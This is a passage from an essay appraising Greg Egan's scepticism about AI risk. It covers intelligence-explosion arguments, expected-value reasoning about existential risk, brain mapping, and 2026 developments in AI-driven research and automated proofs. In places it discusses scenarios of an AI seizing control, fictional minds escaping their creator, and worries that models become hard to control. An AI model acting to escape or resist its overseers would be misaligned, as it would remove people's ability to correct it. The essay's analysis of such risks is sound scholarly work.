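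Whether this feedback causes an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. In a simple model, the first improvement adds one unit of ability, and each improvement leads to another *r* times as large. If *r* is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *r*), which is two units when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1.1, the total passes 1,100 units after fifty rounds and keeps growing. Yudkowsky thought it would be quite a coincidence if the returns fell in the narrow range that lets people keep pace. But *r* need not stay constant, since the easy improvements may come first. The model also leaves out how long each round takes.

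Hanson doubted instead that one project, starting small, could outgrow the rest of the world put together, though he expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth enormously. Farming and industry had each made growth much faster, and in both cases the gains came from many innovations that spread from place to place. He expected AI to improve in the same way, mostly by accumulating many small pieces of knowledge. If he was right, a single AI is unlikely to seize control overnight. But his argument offers less reassurance about AIs with many different owners all surpassing us together, and it doesn't support Egan's view that nothing dramatic will happen.

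A commenter on *What To Do* raised a more technical doubt. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find, and some of the problems involved in making software faster seem to be of this kind. An AI trying to improve its own code might therefore get stuck. Other commenters replied that an AI would rarely need the perfect answer, and that the cases that arise in practice are often much easier than the worst ones. The first commenter answered that for some problems, getting close to the best answer is as hard as finding it. Such problems could slow self-improvement, but nobody in the exchange gave a reason to think they would stop it.

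I would call Egan's objection a good one as far as it goes.

It counts against anyone who was sure that a seed AI would set off an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that an explosion is improbable, which he went on to claim in 2011.

### Tiny chances and vast stakes

That spring the mathematical physicist John Baez was deciding what to do with the rest of his career. He had interviewed Yudkowsky, who told him that environmentalism was the wrong choice. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong thread *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, Yudkowsky compares a future in which 95 per cent of species survive the century with one in which 80 per cent do. He says that even a large chance of the better outcome is almost impossible to trade off against a tiny chance of preventing the extinction of intelligent life. Baez chose environmentalism anyway, and explained why on his blog,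 Azimuth, on 24 April 2011.

Egan joined the discussion there. In a comment that *What To Do* passed on to LessWrong, he claimed that Yudkowsky and Bostrom's strategy was to "contrive probabilities for immensely unlikely scenarios" and adjust the figures until their own pet projects came out ahead of everything else. He thought some people found this irresistible because it appealed to their vanity by offering them the chance to save the universe.

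Bostrom published a clear example two years later, which Thorstad quotes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom conservatively estimates that an existential catastrophe would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people.

But nobody can measure a change of 10⁻⁸ in the risk of extinction. If a project really changes the risk by 10⁻¹³, the expected gain falls to a thousand lives, and at 10⁻¹⁷ it is a tenth of one life. It is even uncertain whether a project will lower the risk or raise it. If it has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 10⁻⁸ and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by as much, the expected gain is two million lives, but if those percentages are reversed, there is an expected loss of two million.

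Bostrom also gives a version with 10⁵² future lives, which puzzled a reader who posted *Help me understand this expected value calculation* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bostrom gives the estimate a one per cent chance of being correct and lowers the risk by 10⁻²⁰, so the expected value should be 10³⁰ lives. But he states it as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10²⁰. The two figures differ by a factor of ten billion, yet the conclusion is the same with either, which illustrates Egan's point.

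Advocates mostly reply that the probability isn't small. On Azimuth, Yudkowsky put the odds of badly made AI wiping us out at easily more than ten per cent, and said that if someone could show they were under one per cent, he would put AI aside and work on more realistic dangers. A later commenter attributes to him a comment under *People neglect small probability events* advising colleagues never to defend their work by saying that a small probability is still worth addressing, partly because it sounds like a weak argument. At ten per cent, advocates don't need to count future generations to justify the work. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 800 million lives, and lowering the risk from 10 to 9.99 per cent would save an expected 800,000.

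This answers Egan's charge that the whole case depends on immensely unlikely scenarios, but a donor also needs to know how much a donation would change the risk, and the chance of reducing even a large danger can be minute. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, told the Singularity Institute that it would not support a project with an infinitesimal chance of success just because success would be so valuable. It compared this to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your money with a threat so enormous that even a tiny chance of its being true seems to justify paying. Yudkowsky invented the thought experiment as a problem for people who reason about expected value. According to *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, his institute had long since disowned arguments from arbitrarily small probabilities, though people at a conference were still making one to the journalist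 Dylan Matthews. Egan's charge was therefore fair against some advocates and at least one passage of Yudkowsky's, but it didn't apply to his main argument.

Another reply is that small risks add up. If the chance of disaster is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At one per cent a year, that is about 39 per cent over fifty years. A commenter on *What To Do* found this convincing, because people will keep trying to build AI and we couldn't work around a runaway AI afterwards, as we could an oil shortage. But the result depends on *p*, which has to be estimated separately. At a hundredth of a per cent a year, the risk over fifty years is only about half a per cent.

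The same formula also makes it harder to argue that the stakes are vast. If a risk of one per cent a year never went away, humanity could expect to last about another century, and its chance of surviving a thousand years would be about one in 23,000. There would be no 10¹⁶ future lives to save. Thorstad argues that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated, and the first mistake he discusses is their handling of cumulative risk. An advocate who claims both a persistent danger and an enormous future has to explain why the danger will fall close to zero after the coming period. Yudkowsky's Sysop would have reduced it that far, but then the calculation of future lives depends on the Sysop working.

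Baez objected more gently to this way of deciding. In a passage quoted in *People neglect small probability events*, he wrote that averages matter when you make the same small bet repeatedly, but that avoiding risk may be wise when the stakes are high and you can't repeat the bet. A critic answered that utility, as economists define it, already includes any dislike of risk. Baez replied that the theorem behind this assumes you can list and rank your options, and that somebody changing careers can't.

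Egan was asked around this time what he would do with $100,000 for charity. In a reply printed in the same LessWrong thread, he said he would look for a tropical medicine research programme that could make good use of the money, and otherwise give it to Médecins Sans Frontières. He wrote, "I do not believe there is an 'existential threat' from AI", and added that $100,000 would have a negligible effect on when AI's benefits arrived or how large they were. He could be right about the effect of the money even if AI is an existential threat.

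In a later comment on Azimuth, Egan wrote that all of Yudkowsky's arguments about AI are "just appeals to intuition of various kinds, as indeed are the counter-arguments." He concluded that nobody else need rearrange their life around Yudkowsky's hunches, and said he would go back to his day job until he had time for refugee support or Baez's project. That is a reasonable reply to a demand for money, but he may have conceded more than he meant to. If the counter-arguments are also appeals to intuition, Egan had no better grounds for calling the scenarios immensely unlikely than Yudkowsky had for saying ten per cent.

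### Uploading in a hurry

Egan answered the transhumanist who thought it criminal to work on anything but uploading by saying that success might be a catastrophe. He told Blackford that if anyone could be uploaded at negligible cost in ten years' time, adjusting at such short notice could cause enough social and political upheaval to make a century of ordinary bloodshed look like "a walk in the park".

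The transhumanist could reply that about sixty million people die every year. If the upheaval killed 200 million people, as wars and mass killings might in a bad century, bringing uploading forward by ten years might still save three times as many. This assumes that an upload counts as the survival of the person, which *Permutation City* gives us reason to doubt, and that nearly everybody would get one. It also assumes that the upheaval would be no worse than a bad century, and Egan's point was that it could be much worse. Neither side can reliably estimate the death toll. Egan doesn't need an estimate to show that people who work on other things aren't murderers, but he would need one to show that slower is better, and delay helps only if people use the time to prepare.

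### Whether Egan contradicts himself

One premise of this last argument is that a technology can be deadly just because it arrives too fast, and people who worry about AI say much the same. Davis is puzzled that Egan holds these people in contempt while sharing so many of their premises. In Egan's fiction, minds can be software, software minds can outpace people, and creatures bred in a computer may turn against the man who bred them. The commenters on *What To Do* noticed that he sometimes writes about civilisations cut off from each other only by a difference in computing speed.

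This isn't an outright contradiction. A premise in a story isn't a forecast, and Egan can believe that artificial minds would be dangerous if they existed but that nobody is close to making them. He told O'Keeffe in 1998 that he was fairly sure there would be conscious software in his lifetime, but one of his examples was a simulated lizard, which could suffer without threatening anybody. He can also accept everything in his novels and still deny that a seed AI would set off an intelligence explosion, or that donating to the Singularity Institute would help.

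Davis has a stronger case if the charge is that Egan's stated reasons don't justify his confidence. The universality claim rules out minds that we could never understand, but to escape from Daniel Cliff, the Phites in *Crystal Nights* only need to think faster than he does and want something he doesn't. Doubts about seed AI don't help Egan much either, because people could build many fast minds by ordinary engineering, with no program rewriting itself. That leaves his judgement that such minds were too remote a prospect in 2011 to deserve anyone's money. This is a claim about dates and probabilities, which neither Turing completeness nor his novels can settle.

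## How Egan's forecasts and doubts compare with events up to December 2026

Egan rarely predicts when things will happen. He told Conyers that he doesn't pretend to know when particular technologies will become practical. When Pavón asked him in 1998 what he would be like in twenty years, Egan said he would probably still be struggling to catch up with real science. But he has made some claims in his own name that we can compare with events.

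| Date | What Egan claimed | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | He won't live to see scanning, which could come fifty years after computers are fast enough | Cannot yet be judged, but looks likely |
| 1998 | Some software will be conscious in his lifetime | Cannot yet be judged |
| 1998 | Giving computers human flexibility and education might take a century or more | Cannot yet be judged, but looks too slow |
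| 2009 | People could understand whatever a more advanced mind told them | Has held so far |
| 2009 | Nobody has good grounds for thinking a runaway seed AI overwhelmingly likely | Cannot yet be judged |
| 2011 | AI is not an "existential threat" | Cannot yet be judged |
| 2012–16 | Google will never make sense of the web with its "AI" | Failed |
| 2026 | Language models' search for proofs will eventually hit scaling limits | Cannot yet be judged |

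### Flies, mice and fifty years

Egan thought scanning would lag behind computing. He told O'Keeffe that even once computers could run a copy of a human being, it might take another fifty years to learn how to scan a person.

Brain maps have improved enormously since then, but from a tiny start. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 620,000 times as many. The fly was female, and singing is a male behaviour, so Egan joked about an "uploaded female fruitfly seeking choral companion". A year later a team led by the Janelia Research Campus mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male, with more than 160,000 neurons. Like both fly maps, the MICrONS project's map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, reported in April 2025, came from dead tissue. It contains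 about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections.

Simulations are already much bigger than the maps. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers ran a model of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model had nearly ten million neurons, about sixty times as many as the male fly's map. But they built it from data on many mice, so it isn't a copy of any one mouse. Egan expected roughly this gap, with computers able to simulate far more of a brain than anyone can scan.

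He also suspected that a scan might need to record which genes were active in each cell. There is some evidence that wiring alone can predict a fair amount about a brain's activity. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the fly connectome into a running model in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts became active. But predicting a feeding reflex falls far short of preserving a fly's memories, let alone a person's.

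Even if a computer that could run a human copy existed today, Egan would be 115 after a further wait of fifty years. His forecast will probably hold unless AI greatly speeds up brain mapping.

### Ability, consciousness and suffering

Egan told Pavón that once computers had the same built-in tools, flexibility and breadth of education as human beings, they would be as conscious as any of us. He added that reaching that point might take a century or more. He was combining a forecast about ability with a philosophical claim that computers with those abilities would be conscious.

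The forecast looks too cautious after only 28 years. Language models have been trained on more text than any person could read, and in 2026 they proved theorems that had defeated specialists. Their flexibility is less impressive. In February Egan (2026) shared a *Guardian* report on a study of ChatGPT Health, which told people to stay at home or book a routine appointment in 51.6 per cent of the cases where they needed to go to hospital immediately. It was also nearly twelve times more likely to play down symptoms if the patient mentioned that a friend thought they were nothing serious. So his condition may not have been met yet, but it probably won't take another seventy years.

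Consciousness is harder to judge because there is no agreed test for it. Someone can accept Egan's claim without thinking today's chatbots are conscious, because his condition includes having the same built-in tools as a human, and a system trained to predict text may lack some that matter. In 2009 he thought conscious software was still remote, and he said in an interview quoted in io9's *Greg Egan Talks Upcoming Books And The Potential Downsides Of Artificial Intelligence* that it was hard even to know which prospects were realistic and which were pure fantasy.

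But he was already worried that such software might suffer. He had told O'Keeffe it would be a horrible irony if we replaced animal experiments with computer simulations and some of the simulations felt as much pain as a lab rat. In 2009 he hoped people would go slowly, because making a new kind of intelligence that was happy with its place in the world would be incredibly daunting.

At least one AI company has acted on this possibility. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models (Business Standard, *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, October 2026). The company says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, replies that AIs aren't conscious and don't suffer. His practical objection is that models told in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to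 control (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, December 2026).

Suleyman could be right about control even if he is wrong about suffering. A company could also forbid cruelty by its users without telling its models anything about their welfare. Egan's warning is a reason to doubt Suleyman's confidence about suffering, since the danger Egan described was that the makers would be sure nothing was wrong. The warning doesn't show that a language model feels anything. Anthropic's rule doesn't cover the case that worried Egan most, because it exempts research, and his suffering lizard and lab rat were both experiments.

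### The wrong Greg Egan

Egan's clearest miss began with an error in Google's search results. In August 2012, a search for him showed a short biography of the novelist beside a photograph of Gregory K. Egan, a professor at Monash University. Google had no correct picture to replace it with, because the novelist keeps photographs of himself off the web. In *Google, the stupidity amplifier* (Nielsen Hayden, 2012), the science fiction editor Patrick Nielsen Hayden complained that somebody at Google had fixed the error only for it to come back. Egan corrected him in the comments, explaining that the picture had disappeared because a Spanish blogger deleted the file, and that when it returned, Google was taking it from Monash's own website, where it was correctly labelled. "I guess that's what they call 'machine learning'," he wrote.

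Other commenters had sensible explanations. One pointed out that Google could rank photographs but had no way to rank the absence of one. A former Google employee said that dozens of overlapping systems analysed the web, so an engineer could remove a bad link from one system and several others might recreate it.

On a page of his own website, which he updated over the next few years, Egan went further and ridiculed the idea that Google's "relentlessly over-hyped 'AI'" would ever manage to understand what it found online. His claim had no time limit, but it applied only to Google and the technology it was selling. He had long believed that machines could think. In June 2016, Egan (2016) reported in *Greg Egan's Blog* that Google's Knowledge Graph, the database behind the panel, was "still clueless" after four years of development.

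The forecast has failed. Google's current models can use several web pages to distinguish between two people who share a name and identify which of them wrote *Diaspora*. They still make errors, and Egan still collects them. In October 2025 Egan (2025) searched for "non-zero complex function", and Google's AI summary included the claim that any entire function (one that is differentiable everywhere in the complex plane) must be constant if it is never zero. The exponential function eᶻ is never zero and isn't constant. The claim came from a question that someone posted on a mathematics forum in 2016, where people refuted it at once. The same sentence of the summary also included the statement that such functions can be written as e^g(z), which is true but contradicts the claim, because g(z) = z gives eᶻ.

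This is much the same mistake as with the photograph. The system found something on the web and presented it as authoritative, although anyone who read the source properly would have known better. The next month, Google's summary of the weather in Egan's suburb described it as "currently sunny" at 10:23 pm. So Egan's complaint about reliability was still justified in late 2025, but he was wrong to go further.

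### How much of the research AI does

When Egan objected to seed AI in 2009, there was hardly any evidence about how much an AI could contribute to making a better one. There is now some evidence, and it is mixed.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than one per cent in February. This doesn't imply any particular increase in the speed of research. Suppose that this work used to take up 26 per cent of everyone's time and that Claude now did it instantly. The other 74 per cent would take as long as before, so research would go at most about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If Claude took over 90 per cent on the same terms, research could go ten times as fast, so most of the speed-up would come when people had very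 little left to do.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of AI's role in its progress. In October it reported no significant acceleration in that progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). AI was writing most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The lab attributed one new model's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment. By the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). Perhaps things changed in between, or he may have counted any help from AI as self-improvement, which is a much weaker claim than that AI had accelerated progress.

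In November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict text they haven't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR (November 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown. We would expect an acceleration like this if AI had begun to speed up AI research, but a few good human ideas or a big enough increase in computing power could produce the same curve. We would learn more from seeing whether the next round of improvements comes faster still.

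These developments make Egan's dismissal of seed AI look dated. He treated it as the sort of idea that is good enough for science fiction, whereas people who doubt it today have to argue about rates of return on research that AI is already doing. But the developments don't amount to an AI rewriting itself into omnipotence, and they don't vindicate anyone who was certain in 2009 that this would happen.

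Egan denied in 2011 that AI was an existential threat, and our survival since then is very weak evidence that he was right. Yudkowsky was warning about a superintelligence that nobody has built yet, so our survival fits both their views.

### Following a proof and finding one

The universality claim has held up better. In November 2026 a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) explains that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. A program called Lean checked the proof, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named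 after, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

This is a small version of what Egan expected to happen with his billion-year-old aliens. The machine found the proof, and people with enough patience could follow it. But following it was much easier than finding it, since the experts had been stuck for years on a problem the machine solved in three days.

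Short proofs are also easier to follow. *About that Erdős problem* reports that OpenAI's counterexample to the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, took fewer than five pages. Nobody knows whether people will keep up when the arguments run to thousands of pages, and some have already declined to try. In October, Karagila (2026) wrote in *Blog posts from 2026* that he hadn't read ChatGPT's Lean proof about the Partition Principle in set theory and didn't intend to. This doesn't contradict Egan, who claimed that people could understand such things given enough time, not that they would think it worth the effort. But understanding isn't much use if nobody has time to acquire it. Collas (2026) worries about whether anyone will keep paying for it, since institutions have never known how to put a price on the work of reaching a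 shared understanding.

Egan has his own theory of how the machines do it. On 9 May Egan (2026) guessed that a language model effectively does something like this:

1. It extracts a set of related proofs from the literature.
2. It breaks them down into small steps.
3. It tries combinations of those steps until some collection of them solves the problem.

Egan called it impressive that anyone could automate these things at all, "even as imperfectly as LLMs do them". But he thinks that if the description is about right, the method must eventually run into the same problem as any other search through combinations. With 1,000 steps to choose from, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten and 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to pick twenty. A program can skip most of these combinations by learning which look promising, as AlphaGo did with moves in Go, but he expects that to be much harder for proofs.

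In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems. It said there had been no progress on the main result in each for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that each solution cost less than $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for an existing model. Nobody can search 10⁴¹ combinations for $2,000, so if the models search the way Egan describes, they must already be very good at choosing where to look. But Willison points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on and failed to solve. If there were thousands, the models would look much more like Egan's brute-force searchers.

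Egan's guess that there is a limit may still be right. But he didn't say where the limit lies, and people who follow steps from the literature also end up combining them. To make the guess useful as a forecast, he would have to specify what sort of theorem the machines won't prove.

### Minds made from text

In Egan's fiction, people mostly become software before anybody builds a comparable mind from scratch, as in *Permutation City*. In the 2009 interview that io9 quotes, he said that his conscious software usually consisted of direct copies of people, so it was "more a matter of us migrating from our bodies". He also said that brain mapping might be the most promising new technology then being developed. The breakthrough came instead from training programs on text, which didn't require mapping anybody's brain. The novels weren't forecasts, so this doesn't count against them, but it may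 help to explain why he was slow to take language models seriously, since a program that predicts the next word doesn't look like a step towards a mind if you expect minds to come from brains.

In *Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"*, Davis finds something uncomfortable about reading Egan in the 2020s, because his 1990s stories imagined the wonders of coming decades, while "Death and the Gorgon" seems to be set "twenty minutes into the future".

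The side-loading in *Zendegi* has a closer counterpart. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model to answer survey questions as each person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, because people aren't perfectly consistent. The model's answers matched their first answers 85 per cent as well as their own second answers did.

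That sounds like a decent Proxy, but a later test gave much weaker results. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their model "twins" on 164 outcomes across 19 studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.2. The twins also varied less than the people did. Egan imagined much the same failure in 2010, when he let a generic brain fill the gaps in Martin's Proxy. The language model presumably falls back on what people in general would say when it lacks information about a particular person. Neither study tested a task like looking after a child, and a father who is right about 85 per cent of the time could still do a lot of harm when he is wrong.

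Companies already sell imitations of the dead to their families. After hearing two radio programmes about these "griefbots" in February 2026, Egan advised people to tell those they love what they need to say now, in their own voice, before "some slimy techbro" can exploit the loss. He called the product a "clumsy digital sock puppet". In the novel he was more sympathetic to Martin, who had a good reason for wanting such an imitation, but he reached much the same conclusion.

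Most of Egan's other recent comments on AI are about unreliable products and the people who promote them. In 2024 he shared the first chapter of *AI Snake Oil*, a sceptical book by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In March 2026 he shared a study in which biased writing suggestions from an AI shifted people's opinions even when researchers had warned them about the bias. On his home page, he asks readers not to seek his feedback on, or endorsement of, "slabs of text disgorged by chatbots". In his story "Understudies", published in October 2025, rich children grow up with a digital Cyrano that helps them talk their way into the best jobs, while four friends try to prove that other kinds of minds might still have an advantage.

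His remark in May about automated proofs is the nearest he has come to a documented change of mind, though the change is modest. He was impressed by something language models can do but expected it to reach a limit. He has not publicly withdrawn his 2009 claims about seed AI or his 2011 claims about existential threats, but he hasn't publicly repeated them in light of the past year either, so his silence is weak evidence that he still holds them.
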